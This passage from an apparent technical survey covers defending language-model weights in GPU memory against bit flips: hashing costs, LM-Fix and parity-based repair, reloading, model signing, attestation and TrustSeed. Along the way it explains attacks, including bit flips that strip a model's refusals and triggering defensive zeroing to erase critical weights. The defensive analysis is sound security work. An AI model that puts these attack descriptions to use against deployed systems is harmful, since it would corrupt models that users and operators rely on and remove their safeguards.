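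The same limit applies when the model generates text for a single user. It has to read all of its weights for each token, so a token also takes at least 11 milliseconds. A separate full check for every token would at best double the time per token. An answer of 200 tokens takes at least 2.3 seconds, and one full check per answer adds 0.5% to that time.

Batching further reduces the checking time per answer. If the server answers 32 users together, each pass through the weights produces 32 tokens, but the check still reads the weights only once. The 11 milliseconds then come to about a third of a millisecond per answer.

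A full check requires more reading relative to inference in mixture-of-experts models. Qwen3-30B-A3B has about 30 billion weights but uses only about 3 billion of them for each token. A full check must also read the experts that a token doesn't use, so it reads about as much as processing ten tokens does.

Spreading a model over several cards doesn't make the check slower, because each card can check its own part. The time depends on how much memory each card has and how fast the card can read it. The A6000 can read its 48 gigabytes in about 60 milliseconds, however large the whole model is.

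### Hashing on the graphics card

The time to read the weights is a lower limit on the time to check them, and computing a cryptographic hash takes much longer. *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) presents a library that hashes models on the GPU as they load, to catch tampering in the supply chain. The same hashing would work equally well for a run-time check. Each thread hashes a block of 8,192 bytes, and other threads then combine the digests in pairs until one remains, forming a structure called a Merkle tree.

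The weights don't lie in one piece, because the PyTorch framework puts each layer's tensors wherever it finds free memory. Gan and Ghodsi tried three ways around this:

- **Coalesced** hashing first copies all the tensors into one continuous buffer. It needs a second copy of the model, which for GPT2-XL, with 1.6 billion weights, took 8.6 gigabytes.
- **Per-layer** hashing builds one tree for each tensor and combines the results. It needed only 54 megabytes extra for GPT2-XL and gives a digest for every layer, but it was usually the slowest. It did worst on ResNet-152, which has few weights spread over 932 tensors.
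- **In-place** hashing gives the threads a lookup table with the address and size of every tensor, so one tree can cover them all where they lie. It was the fastest in most tests and also needed 54 megabytes.

In-place hashing on an RTX A6000 was 11 to 269 times faster than hashing on the CPU. The smallest gain was for GPT2 with SHA-256, and the largest was for GPT2-XL with SHA3, a newer standard hash. The gain was smaller for SHA-256 because modern CPUs have special instructions for it. Using SHA-256, an A100, a data-centre GPU, hashed GPT2-XL 52 times faster than the CPU.

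These are again ratios to a slow baseline. The test machine had a 64-core processor, but ordinary file hashing is sequential, so most of the cores were presumably idle. Hashing with a Merkle tree on all 64 cores would close much of the gap.

Gan and Ghodsi don't list throughputs, but their text allows a rough estimate. Hashing GPT2-XL on the CPU took up to 26 seconds, depending on the hash. If SHA3 took that long, a 269-fold speed-up brings the time down to about 0.1 seconds for some 6.4 gigabytes of weights, or around 65 gigabytes per second. That is less than a tenth of the card's memory read speed, so the hash computation seems to be the bottleneck.

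Sentry also tests lattice hashing, which adds up the block digests instead of hashing them in pairs. The digests can be added in any order, so small layers can join the total while large ones are still running. This made the per-layer version 5 to 41% faster, and the speed-ups over the CPU ranged from 5 to 500 times. But an attacker who can write to memory could look for a set of changed blocks whose digests add up to the old total. Lattice hashes normally use digests of about two kilobytes to make that infeasible, while Sentry's are 64 bytes, so the Merkle tree is safer for checking weights.

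Sentry also signs the digest on the card, which takes about 9 milliseconds. A run-time check doesn't need to repeat that step.

Intel Labs proposes a similar framework in *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models*, with SHA-256 and SHA-384 programs for Intel's GPUs and a mode that hashes models too large for the card's memory piece by piece. According to the paper, the time to verify a 100-gigabyte model drops from minutes to seconds. The paper also claims a latency below a millisecond per gigabyte, which would mean more than a terabyte per second, or 100 gigabytes in under a tenth of a second. It reports no measured throughput to support either figure.

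SHA-256 runs 64 rounds on each 64-byte block, and each round takes a couple of dozen operations, so a block takes well over a thousand. The paper's theoretical argument counts only about 64 operations per block, and so concludes that the real limit is memory bandwidth, which reaches 3 terabytes per second on the best cards. Sentry's tens of gigabytes per second are a better figure for planning.

Processors are slower, and their speeds vary a lot. Intel's paper estimates that hashing 10,000 models of 50 gigabytes one after another would take 50 to 100 hours, which works out to 1.4 to 2.8 gigabytes per second. Wang and colleagues' check ran at 124 megabytes per second, less than a tenth of that speed, and would take over a minute on the 8-gigabyte model. It was a prototype running on a 2017 processor that lacks the special SHA-256 instructions.

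If the weights are in the memory of a separate graphics card, a processor has to fetch them before checking them. Intel's paper gives the speed of the connection, PCIe 5.0, as 32 gigabytes per second, so copying 8 gigabytes takes a quarter of a second. The check proposed in *Bit-Flip Vulnerability of Shared KV-Cache Blocks in LLM Serving Systems* also copies each cached block to the processor, but this takes less time for small blocks than it would for a whole model.

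### How often can an operator afford it?

With the speed known, the overhead follows from a simple division:

overhead = (share of weights checked × model size ÷ hashing speed) ÷ time between checks

For the 8-gigabyte model and a single user, this gives:

| Check | Time for all weights | Once per token | Once per 200-token answer | Every five minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading only, 700 GB/s | 11 ms | 100% | 0.5% | 0.004% |
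| Merkle tree on the GPU, 65 GB/s | 0.12 s | 1,080% | 5.4% | 0.04% |
| SHA-256 on an i7-8700, 0.124 GB/s | 65 s | impossible | 2,800% | 22% |

A simple checksum could come close to the first row if it reads the weights in order, but would be much further off if it interleaves them. The check in the last row uses a processor core rather than the graphics card, so it may not slow the model at all, but it can't finish more than about once a minute.

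Checking an eighth of the weights eight times takes as much time as checking all of them once, so an operator can start by deciding how much of the card's time to spend on checking. At 1%, the check hashes 0.65 gigabytes per second and covers the 8-gigabyte model every 12 seconds. At 5%, it takes two and a half seconds. HASHTAG gets below these figures only by never checking most of the layers.

Liu and Chen's own defence is an alternative to checking. It mixes the inputs of each layer so that no single weight multiplies an unusually large value, which makes any one flipped bit less harmful. On an H200, a current data-centre card, with eight prompts at a time, it added 5.2 to 14.1% to the time for reading a prompt and 0.5 to 9.8% to the time for generating a token. A full cryptographic check after every answer adds overhead in the same range, and a check every few minutes adds almost nothing.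 But the mixing also limits the damage done before anyone notices the tampering.

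## What can be done once a check fails?

A failed check means the weights in memory no longer match their reference values. The operator can then stop the model, reload it from a clean copy, set the damaged part to zero, or work out the original values and write them back.

| Response | What the check must supply | What else the response needs | The model afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | An alarm | A backup system, or users who can wait | Offline |
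| Reload | An alarm (a location makes it faster) | A clean copy | Exact |
| Zero the flagged group | A location, to within a few hundred weights at most | Nothing | Somewhat worse |
| Repair | An alarm, or the layer at fault | Redundant data about the weights | Exact, if there are few enough errors |

If a digest of the whole model or one of HASHTAG's layer hashes doesn't match, the system can stop or reload the weights. RADAR's checksums cover small groups of weights, so the system can also set only the flagged groups to zero. Li and colleagues argue that halting the system, downloading clean weights or handing over to a second system can all take too long. A pause of a few seconds is acceptable for a chat service but not for the controller of a moving car, where a degraded model may be better than no model.

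### Why zeroing a whole group can help

Most weights are close to zero, so zero is usually a better guess at a corrupted weight's original value than the value now in memory. Suppose a bit flip turns the 12 in the group 12, −7, 30 and 5 into −116, an error of 128. Setting all four weights to zero leaves errors of 12, 7, 30 and 5, which add up to only 54 even if they all push the output the same way.

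In a group of 512, the many small errors can add up to more than the one large error. Interleaving helps because it takes a few weights from each of many filters, whereas losing a block of 512 neighbouring weights can remove a large part of one filter.

Li and colleagues measured accuracy after ten flips by progressive bit search, with RADAR zeroing every group it flagged:

| | ResNet-20, G = 8 | ResNet-20, G = 32 | ResNet-18, G = 128 | ResNet-18, G = 512 |
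|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean model | 90.15% | 90.15% | 69.79% | 69.79% |
| After ten flips | 18.01% | 18.01% | 0.18% | 0.18% |
| After zeroing, neighbouring weights | 80.86% | 61.62% | 62.69% | 57.46% |
| After zeroing, interleaved weights | 81.07% | 61.32% | 66.33% | 60.69% |

The paper's abstract gives a recovered accuracy of "above 69%" for ResNet-18, but the best result in the table is 67.51%, after only five flips with G = 128. The introduction and conclusion give above 60%, which matches the table.

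Zeroing ten groups of 512 removes at most 5,120 weights, or 0.04% of ResNet-18, yet the repaired model is still nine percentage points less accurate than the clean one. One reason is that the attack targets the layers where changes do the most damage, so the zeroed groups are in those layers too. Another is that flips the check missed stay in the model. Smaller groups would remove fewer undamaged weights, but groups of 128 need about 22 kilobytes of storage, four times as much as groups of 512.

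Zeroing a group of weights also makes its stored check bits outdated. The group's sum becomes 0, so its check bits become 0,0, while the stored bits still match the original weights. About three in four zeroed groups will then fail every later check, unless the system keeps a list of the groups it has zeroed.

### Setting off the zeroing on purpose

If the defence zeroes every group that fails its check, an attacker can remove 512 weights by flipping the sign bit of one that hardly matters. ResNet-18's first layer has only 19 groups of 512, so 19 flips, one in each group, would erase it. An attacker who doesn't know the grouping would need about 67 random flips on average to hit all 19. That is more than the ten flips that ruin an undefended model, but this attack needs no gradients and works because the defence is running. An operator can limit the damage by capping the number of groups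 the system may zero before it stops and reloads.

This is much worse in language models, because some of them depend on a handful of individual weights. In *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026) set such weights to zero at positions that earlier research had identified, then tested the models on ARC-Easy, multiple-choice science questions where guessing scores about 25%.

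| Model | Weights set to zero | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | 2 | 60.6% | 27.0% |
| OLMo-7B | 2 | 73.3% | 60.5% |
| Phi-3-mini | 6 | 81.9% | 34.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 1 | 80.3% | 25.6% |
| Llama-3-8B | 3 | 80.8% | 25.1% |

OLMo-7B's perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, rose from 9.59 to 42,024. The model looks fairly robust here because it could still choose among four given answers, but it could hardly have written an answer itself.

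Zeroing the two largest weights in each of five other models, including Qwen2.5-1.5B and Gemma-2-9B, had no measurable effect. Those models may still have critical weights, because Subramanian and colleagues chose the weights by size, while the earlier research had found the critical ones by looking for spikes in the values inside the running model.

A random fault is very unlikely to hit the same group as one of the few critical weights, since a model with seven billion weights has nearly 14 million groups of 512. But an attacker who knows the grouping can flip the sign of any other weight in a critical weight's group, which makes the defence zero the critical weight too. Zeroing also does little against the attack by Galil and colleagues, which flips the signs of large weights, because it replaces −w with 0 when the model needs w. Zeroing suits a small floating-point weight that an exponent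 flip has made enormous, but an operator who uses it on a language model should keep exact copies of the critical weights in trusted storage.

### Solving for the original weights

LM-Fix, the detector by Tahmasivand and colleagues that runs a fixed test input through a language model, can also restore the damaged weights exactly. It works in these steps:

1. Before deployment, the operator runs the test input through the clean model and stores the output just before the model picks a token. The operator also stores test results for each layer.
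2. A different output while the model is in use raises an alarm.
3. LM-Fix first clears the cache and repeats the test, and stops there if the mismatch has gone.
4. Otherwise it compares each layer's output with the stored one to find the damaged layers.
5. Within a damaged layer, each output value depends on one column of the weight matrix, so the wrong values reveal the damaged columns. Rotating the matrix by 90 degrees and repeating the test reveals the rows.
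6. The damaged weights must lie where those rows and columns cross. LM-Fix treats them as unknowns and solves linear equations for them.

The group 12, −7, 30 and 5 can serve as one column. Two stored tests multiply these weights by (1, 1, 1, 1) and (1, 2, 3, 4), which gives 40 and 108. An attacker flips the sign bits of 12 and −7, turning them into −116 and 121. The first test still gives 40, because the two changes cancel, but the second now gives 236. If the row search has shown that only the first two weights, a and b, are suspect, the equations are

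a + b + 30 + 5 = 40

a + 2b + 90 + 20 = 108

Subtracting them gives b = −7, and then a = 12.

Solving for two unknown weights takes two stored results, and LM-Fix stores enough to restore up to 50 weights per layer. The limit is per layer because the search flags every weight where a damaged row crosses a damaged column. If 50 damaged weights lie in 50 different rows and columns, the search flags 2,500 suspect weights, 50 in each damaged column, so each of those columns needs 50 equations.

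For floating-point models, LM-Fix reads each weight's bits as an integer before doing this arithmetic, so rounding can't introduce errors into the solution. The stored data takes up 1.9 to 5% of the model's memory.

### How well LM-Fix detects and repairs faults

Tahmasivand and colleagues tested LM-Fix on ten language models by flipping single random bits, 500,000 times per model. With a 200-token test input, LM-Fix detected between 91.1% (Llama 2 13B) and 99.8% (Phi 4 mini) of the flips. The abstract gives "more than 94%", but five of the ten models fall below that. Testing after every prompt added 1.0 to 7.7% to the running time. A 1,000-token input raised detection to between 96.8 and 99.9%, and the overhead to between 3.5 and 28.9%.

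Most of the missed flips were in the lowest bits of the weights and had no meaningful effect on perplexity. LM-Fix therefore tests whether the model still behaves the same on one input, which is weaker than checking that the bits are unchanged.

Those rates are for random flips. For flips chosen by an attacker, there are results for one model, Llama 3.2 3B in an 8-bit floating-point format. Tahmasivand and colleagues ran two published attacks that use 5 to 25 flips to remove a model's refusal to help with harmful requests, and LM-Fix detected and repaired every case. Neither attack was designed to evade LM-Fix. *BitFlipScope* (Karamat, Saif and Chamon, 2025) objects that a fixed test input may leave some paths through the weights unused, which an attacker could exploit. This gap, which a hash of the weights doesn't have, seems especially serious for mixture-of-experts models, because a flip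 in an expert that the test never reaches can't change the test's output.

LM-Fix repaired the weights more than 100 times faster than reloading the whole model from the local disk or a remote server. Part of that advantage comes from finding the damaged layer, which would speed up reloading too, since fetching one of 32 equal layers takes about a thirty-second of the time. Tahmasivand and colleagues also didn't compare the repair with reloading from a copy in the computer's main memory, which can send 8 gigabytes to the graphics card in about a quarter of a second. LM-Fix makes the most sense on devices without a clean copy nearby.

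The repair data also needs protection, because an altered entry would produce wrong weights. For a 16-gigabyte model, this data takes up 300 to 800 megabytes, far too much for on-chip memory. Comparing the repaired layer with a digest in trusted storage would catch such errors.

*MILR* (Ponader, Kundu and Solihin, 2020), an earlier system, shows why LM-Fix repairs only a few weights. MILR can recompute every weight of some layers from a stored input and output. This helps with encrypted memory, where one flipped bit can scramble 16 bytes, too many for ordinary error correction. But the stored data took up 6.81 MB for a network with 6.68 MB of weights, and 8.50 MB for another with 9.56 MB. MILR keeps this data on disk, where a plain copy of the weights, with a hash to detect the damage, would do the same job.

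### Parity hidden in the weights

Error-correcting codes store parity bits that a decoder can use to find which bits are wrong. *SANAI* hides these parity bits inside the model, so they take no additional memory.

- **Choosing what to protect.** The operator flips random bits in one layer at a time and measures the loss of accuracy. Only the most sensitive layers get protection, and only for the top few bits of each weight.
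- **Computing the parity.** In the lighter of its two main settings, a codeword covers the top four bits of 24 weights, which is 96 bits, and has 32 parity bits. The decoder can correct up to four wrong bits per codeword.
- **Hiding the parity.** The parity goes into the low-order bits of less sensitive layers, called carriers. A secret key scrambles it, so nobody can read it without the key.
- **Spreading the flips.** The same key decides which weights share a codeword, so flips on neighbouring weights land in different codewords.

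In the main test, progressive bit search flipped 500 bits in ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and cut its accuracy to 10.1%, about chance. With 10% of the weights protected, correction restored accuracy to 94.9%, almost the clean level. When each codeword instead covered neighbouring weights, the same flips put more errors in 22 codewords than the code could correct, and accuracy stayed at 10.1%, so the recovery depends on the keyed interleaving.

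Correction can repair only the weights covered by parity. On ImageNet, the decoder corrected every protected codeword in ResNet-18 after 500 flips, but accuracy was still only 1.5% because of flips in the other 90% of the weights. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, 160 flips by the SilentStriker attack lowered the score on the MMLU knowledge test from 70% to 37%, and correction restored it to 70%. For this to work, the layers to protect had to be chosen by a ranking based on gradients. Ranking layers by the size of their weights left the attacked ones unprotected, and the model collapsed.

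*SANAI* assumes that flips hit the protected layers but not the carriers. It also reports a test without this assumption, in which 12% of bits were flipped at random throughout the model. ResNet-18 then scored 89.3% on CIFAR-10, compared with 93.1% when the carriers stayed clean and 10.8% without protection. This is good for random faults, but an attacker could target the carriers. Wrong parity bits count towards the same limit as wrong weight bits, so in the lighter setting, five wrong parity bits in one codeword are enough to make decoding fail even if the weights are intact.

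A decoder can also corrupt weights further when a block has more errors than the code can handle. The researchers' hardware version, which corrects weights as they arrive, wrongly "corrected" 44 to 47% of such blocks. Their preferred hardware design therefore only flags errors and leaves correction to software. As with LM-Fix, the operator should compare the corrected weights with a digest. The digest should be computed after the parity is hidden in the weights, because hiding it changes them.

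### When there is no clean copy

BitFlipScope, by Karamat and colleagues, looks for the damaged block of a language model when the operator has no clean copy or stored reference. Each block adds its result to a running total that passes through the whole model. BitFlipScope makes one block's contribution slightly larger or smaller and measures how the model's error changes on a few hundred test questions. The error rises sharply when a damaged block's contribution grows and falls when it shrinks, but barely changes for a healthy block.

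The operator then silences that block by multiplying its contribution by zero. This works fairly well because neighbouring blocks do similar things:

| Model | MMLU score, clean | After one flip | With the block silenced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 61% | 3.2% | 51% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 69% | 3.9% | 56% |

BitFlipScope found the right block in all eight single-block tests, four on each model. A loss of 10 to 13 points is still substantial, so the method is a way to keep a device running until a clean copy arrives. The damage must be large enough to affect results on the test questions, so the method might miss an attack that only changes the answers to chosen prompts.

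*BARE-AI* (Rahaman, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2026) uses hardware counters to monitor the values inside the network and find suspicious layers. It then finds weights unusually far from the layer's average and resets them toward normal values. This repair brings image models close to their original accuracy, but language models recover only part of theirs. One reason may be that critical weights are unusually large even in a healthy model. The repair also misses attacks that keep every changed weight within its layer's normal range, as the one-bit attack on BF16 models does.

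### Where the clean copy comes from

Reloading the weights from a stored copy restores them exactly, without other repair methods. *FT-CNN* (2020) already did this. It recomputes a checksum of the weights after a computation and reloads them from the stored model if the checksum has changed.

Karamat and colleagues point out that large models are harder to reload, because storage and network speed limit how fast a server can fetch the weights, and the saved files may themselves be corrupt. The second problem is easy to solve if the operator already keeps a reference digest. The server can check the saved copy against the digest before loading it and check the weights again afterwards.

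A copy in main memory is quicker to fetch than one on disk, but Rowhammer can damage it too, and an attacker with root can rewrite it. Rereading the file may not fetch it from disk, because operating systems cache recently read files in memory. In the *BridgeHammer* attack, the GPU used weights from this cache, so reloading the file could return the same damaged bytes unless the server discarded the cached copy first.

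If a check has a separate reference value for each small block, the server can reload only the blocks that failed, which is much less data than the full set of weights. With RADAR, this means 512 bytes per flagged group. If a clean copy is available, fetching those bytes is better than zeroing them, because it restores the group exactly and gives an attacker no way to erase weights.

### Loading onto the same weak cells

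Rowhammer flips bits in particular weak memory cells, which stay weak after a reload. If the server reloads the clean weights to the same addresses, the same bit of the same weight returns to the same cell, and the attacker can repeat the attack without a new search.

The server should therefore put the reloaded block somewhere else and leave the old location unused. This needs spare memory for one block, or for a second copy of the model if the server moves everything. The server could instead shift the weights by a few bytes, which takes less memory. The weak cell then holds a different bit, probably a less important one, but an attacker with thousands of weak cells to choose from may soon find another that holds an important bit.

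NVIDIA's cards with ECC do something similar in hardware. According to Lin and colleagues, a double error makes the card retire the affected row and use a spare one after the next reset. The spares can run out, and after nine such errors in one memory bank, or 512 across the card, the card reports that it is defective and qualifies for replacement. A mismatch found by a software check doesn't trigger this process, because the hardware has detected no error.

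### When the alarm is the attack

An attacker who can't make a model give wrong answers may try to stop it from answering, and the response to a failed check can help them do it. Intel's original SGX design halts the whole machine when it finds a wrong MAC in protected memory. As *SoK* (2022) explains, an attacker can set up their own protected region and flip one bit in it to take down everyone else on the same computer. *Another Flip in the Wall of Rowhammer Defenses* (2017) recommends stopping only the protected programs and returning an error code. A weight check should likewise stop the affected model rather than the server.

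An attacker can take a graphics card with ECC offline by causing double errors, since each one forces a reset, and recovery on a cloud system can take up to 20 minutes. Lin and colleagues caused about one such error per hour on the A6000 and estimate one every 20 minutes for the A5000. With 20 minutes of recovery after each error, the A6000 would be offline a quarter of the time and the A5000 half of it. At the A6000's rate, causing nine errors in one bank would take about nine hours of hammering, not counting the resets, and might get a working card sent back as defective.

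Software checks can cause outages too, and strict checks make outages easier to cause because a hash check fails whether a flip ruins the model or only changes the lowest bit of an unimportant weight. Reloading and rehashing an 8-gigabyte model takes about 0.4 seconds at the speeds estimated earlier. GPUThor produces about one flip per second on the A5000, so if every flip hit the weights, the model would spend more than a third of its time reloading. Fetching only the damaged blocks would cut the reloading time to almost nothing.

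Memory errors are rare in healthy hardware, so a second mismatch within minutes suggests either a failing card or an attacker on the same machine. Reloading the weights fixes neither, so repeated alarms call for a different response. LM-Fix alerts an administrator when flips persist. The operator can also move the model to another card and stop sharing the old one with other users. Before overwriting a damaged block, the server should save a copy, because the positions of the flipped bits help to tell the two causes apart. Scattered flips in low-order bits suggest faulty memory, while several flipped sign bits in the most sensitive layers are hard to explain by chance.

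## How does a signed model file become a statement about the running model?

Every check described so far needs a reference value computed from clean weights, and the best repairs need a clean copy to reload. Both come from the files the model's publisher released. To know that a server is running the published model, a user needs a chain of checks from those files to the weights in GPU memory. Current systems check the files well but the loaded weights poorly.

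### What a publisher signs

A model usually comes as a folder with weight files, a configuration file and a tokenizer, which splits text into tokens. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) has a standard, OMS, for signing such folders. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a separate signature file. This file holds a manifest, which lists every file in the model with its hash, and a digital signature over the whole list.

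Verification takes three steps:

1. Verify the signature on the manifest with the signer's public key.
2. Check that the signer is the expected publisher.
3. Hash the files on disk and compare each result with the manifest.

Checking a signature without checking who signed it is nearly useless, because anyone can sign a tampered model under their own name. IBM's *Signature verification*, a guide for users of its Granite models, therefore has them enter IBM's signing identity in the command.

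A single manifest also ties the files together, so the check fails if someone swaps in the tokenizer from an older version, even if the publisher once signed that tokenizer too. Hashing each file separately lets a computer process many files at once. It also lets users verify only the files they need, according to the Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025).

Anyone who steals a publisher's signing key can sign as the publisher. *Taming the Wild West of ML*, from the open-source signing project Sigstore, recommends short-lived certificates instead of permanent keys. Sigstore issues each certificate to a particular developer or training workflow, and it is valid for about as long as it takes to sign one model. Sigstore also records the signature in a log. A rogue insider can still sign a bad model, but the publisher can use the log to notice.

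NVIDIA has shipped every model in its NGC catalogue with an OMS signature since March 2025.

### Between the signature and the GPU

According to CoSAI, a valid signature guarantees that nobody changed the files between signing and verification. An insider could still have altered the weights after training but before signing, so CoSAI recommends signing as early as possible and again at publication. It also recommends verifying the files right after download and again just before loading them into memory.

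| Where the weights are | Who checks what | What can change after the check |
|---|---|---|
| With the publisher | The publisher hashes and signs the files | Stored or transmitted copies |
| On a model hub | The hub may verify the signature on upload | The hub's copy, or the download |
| On the operator's disk | The operator verifies the signature and the signer | The files on disk |
| In the computer's main memory | Usually nobody, unless the loader hashes what it reads | The copy in memory, before or during the transfer |
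| In GPU memory | Usually nobody | Any bit, for as long as the model runs |

Sigstore's *Trusting AI Models in Kubernetes* presents an add-on that automates signature checks in Kubernetes, a system that runs programs in containers across many machines. The add-on starts a small container that verifies the model's signature, and the model server starts only if verification succeeds. The add-on was an early version when Sigstore described it, and it checks only workloads that carry a special label when they are created.

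The model server then reads the files itself. If they are on shared storage, another machine with write access could change them after the check. The add-on doesn't check again while the server runs.

### Why the file's hash doesn't match GPU memory

Comparing a hash of the weights in GPU memory with the signed manifest does not reliably link the signed file to the running model, because the hashes often differ even when nobody has tampered with the weights.

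Suppose a file stores the weights 0.24, −0.14, 0.60 and 0.10 in BF16, which takes eight bytes. Several ordinary steps change them on the way to the GPU:

- **Quantisation.** With a scale factor of 0.02, the server stores the integers 12, −7, 30 and 5 in four bytes. Another program might choose the scale so that the largest weight becomes 127, which gives 51, −30, 127 and 21.
- **Merged adapters.** An adapter is a small set of extra weights from later fine-tuning, which many servers add to the original ones. If it adds 0.02 to the first weight, the server stores 13 instead of 12.
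- **Splitting.** With two GPUs, one may hold 12 and −7 and the other 30 and 5, so neither holds the whole model.
- **Changed formats.** The server may convert BF16 to FP16, or rearrange the weights to suit the hardware.

CoSAI asks for a new signature after every such transformation. This works when somebody publishes the quantised model as a separate file, but a server that converts weights while loading them produces bytes that nobody has signed.

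The operator needs a new reference value for the weights in their final form, after conversion from the signed file. If the conversion always gives the same bytes, the operator can run it on a clean machine and compute one digest per GPU in advance. These digests are valid only for one combination of software version, settings and number of GPUs.

Otherwise the loader has to make the reference value, and it can do so safely in this order:

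1. Read the file into protected memory.
2. Hash that copy and compare it with the signed manifest.
3. Convert the same copy, without reading the file again.
4. Hash the converted weights and store the digest in trusted storage.
5. Copy the weights to the GPU, hash them there, and compare.

A loader that rereads the file before converting it could pick up a change made after step 2. A loader that hashes the weights only after the transfer could record a damaged copy as the reference. The loader must also be trustworthy, because a malicious one could alter the weights and then compute a digest that matches them.

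### Proving which code did the checking

Attestation lets someone outside the machine find out which loader ran. When a protected virtual machine starts, the processor hashes its software. It then signs that hash together with a random number from the person asking, so nobody can reuse an old answer:

attestation = Sign(hardware key; hash of the code, random number)

Tinfoil (2026), a company that runs models in protected machines, explains that the processor's measurement covers the machine's state at launch, but the weights arrive later. One solution is to put the expected digest of the weights into the software that the processor measures.

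*Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026) uses a start-up loader to link the model files to the running model. The attested software image contains digests of the weights, tokenizer and configuration. The loader checks the downloaded files against these digests before it lets vLLM, a widely used program for serving language models, load the model. The GPU must also pass its own attestation, which covers the card and its confidential-computing mode but not the weights.

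If the host controls the storage, it could change the files after the signature check but before vLLM reads them. The check also misses bits that flip in GPU memory after loading.

### Checking every disk read

Tinfoil's Modelwrap closes the gap between checking the weights and reading them. It packs the weights into a read-only disk image and, like Gan and Ghodsi's library, uses a Merkle tree. The tree combines hashes of the image's 4-kilobyte blocks into a single root hash. Each hash takes 32 bytes, so a block holds 128 of them, and the whole tree adds about 0.8% to the image's size.

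A 140-gigabyte model has about 34 million blocks with four levels of hashes above them, so checking one block means hashing at most five blocks, including the data block itself.

The Linux kernel receives the root hash in its start-up settings, which the attestation covers. Whenever vLLM reads from the disk, a part of the kernel called dm-verity checks each block against the root hash. If a block doesn't match, vLLM gets a read error instead of the data, so a host can't get altered weights past this check even by swapping blocks during loading.

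For a public model, anyone can download the same version, build the image and compare the root hash with the one in the attestation. For a private model, users can't rebuild the image, but they can confirm that the root hash stays the same from day to day.

In Tinfoil's tests, building the image took 4 minutes 5 seconds for a 183-gigabyte model and 13 minutes 25 seconds for a 554-gigabyte model. Loading from a fast disk took about 80% longer with the check. Both delays occur outside normal operation, because the image needs building only once and the server normally loads the model only when it starts.

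Tinfoil writes that a matching root hash means the protected machine "is running exactly those weights". More precisely, a match means the machine could not have read different weights from its disk. If vLLM then quantises the weights, the root hash covers only the weights before quantisation.

Modelwrap would not detect a bit flip in GPU memory because, as Tinfoil states, dm-verity is no longer involved once the weights are there. A restart would then remove the evidence of the flip.

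### Hashing once and citing the digest

In several 2026 designs, attested code hashes the weights it has loaded and reports the digest, rather than relying on one fixed in advance. *PAL\*M* (2026) uses evidence from Intel's protected virtual machines and NVIDIA's H100 to attest to operations on generative models, including inference and chat sessions.

*Attestable Audit* (2026) applies the idea to a company that wants to keep its weights secret. The server's code is public, so a client can use the attestation to check that the server computes the digest correctly. An auditor tests the same weights in a protected machine and certifies, for example, their score on a test of resistance to malicious prompts. If the server's digest matches the auditor's, the client knows that the server loaded the audited model. If a bit in the weights flips after the server computes its digest, the digests still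 match, but the certified score may no longer describe the model.

Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, go further by signing a statement for each answer. The system hashes the base model and its adapter once at start-up and signs the digest. Each statement covers the instructions, the input, the answer and that signed digest. A verifier who accepts the statement concludes that the hashed model produced the answer.

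Hashing took 58 to 65 seconds for models with seven to nine billion parameters, which explains why the system does it only once. If the weights are in a 16-bit format, that is roughly 0.3 gigabytes per second, so the CPU probably did the hashing, not the GPU. Signing each statement in hardware took only 0.07 to 0.13% of the running time. Using a signing key that stays inside the protected machine and that the hardware certifies once cut this to between 0.003 and 0.005%.

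Suppose the server hashes the weights at 9:00, a bit flips in GPU memory at 10:00, and a user asks a question at 10:05. The system signs a statement containing the 9:00 digest. The signature is valid and the digest is the expected one, yet different weights produced the answer. The protected environment makes such a flip harder to cause, but the flip can't be detected from the statement.

Hashing the weights again after every answer would narrow the gap. At the GPU hashing speed estimated earlier, about 65 gigabytes per second, hashing 16 gigabytes of weights takes a quarter of a second. Duddu and He's system runs a second model that checks each answer for leaked private information, and an answer that passes takes 10.5 to 11.8 seconds in total. The extra hashing would add a little over 2% to that time.

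*KNOX* (Duddu, Caulfield and He, 2026) records what AI agents do so that regulators can check it. It hashes the weights once per run, which covers one task or a group of tasks, instead of once per start-up. A bit flip during a run would go unnoticed until the next run. The next digest would differ from the expected value, provided that the hash reads the weights in GPU memory and not another copy.

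Hashing on the GPU also protects the transfer from main memory. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* proposes it partly because an attacker could otherwise alter the weights after the processor has checked them and before the GPU uses them. For now, the proposal makes verification faster but does not prove that the result is genuine. The paper's comparison of present and future hardware lists hardware attestation and tamper-proof verification only for systems with TDX Connect, Intel's planned extension of its protected virtual machines to GPUs.

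### Testing the running model from outside

TrustSeed tests the weights by running the model, so it covers them in whatever form they have in memory. Alsharkawy, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *TrustSeed*, designed it for a company that has placed copies of a language model on many devices. The company's server keeps a clean copy and acts as the verifier:

1. The server sends a random token and a secret seed to a protected part of the device.
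2. The protected part uses the seed to pick some weights and change each by a relative amount.
3. The device runs the model once on the token.
4. The protected part hashes the values from the last hidden layer together with the output probabilities, signs the hash and returns it.
5. The server does the same with its clean copy and compares the hashes, while the device undoes the changes.

The seed prevents the device from replaying a stored answer. Suppose the weights are 12, −7, 30 and 5 and the input is four ones, so the clean output is 40. Without the seed, an attacker who had damaged the model could keep returning 40. If the seed raises the third weight by 10%, to 33, the right answer becomes 43, but a device whose first weight has become −116 would compute −85. Because the changes are relative, they don't repair a damaged weight that the seed happens to pick. The same 10% change would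 turn −116 into −127.6, whereas the undamaged weight would become 13.2.

Alsharkawy and colleagues found that changing 700 weights flipped about 30% of the output bits, against the 50% expected if the old and new outputs were unrelated. An attacker can't guess the hash from that. But the model runs outside the protected part, so an attacker who controls the device could copy the changed weights and apply the same changes to a clean model. A time limit on the reply defends against this.

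TrustSeed can detect a bit that flipped in GPU memory before a test, but not reliably. In experiments that flipped the top bit of randomly chosen weights 1,000 times per setting, it detected a single flip only about 70% of the time and needed seven flips to reach 100%, although the abstract describes it as detecting "even single-bit alterations". It did detect the targeted attacks, including one flip that raised GPT-2 Medium's perplexity from 37.7 to about 10^45.

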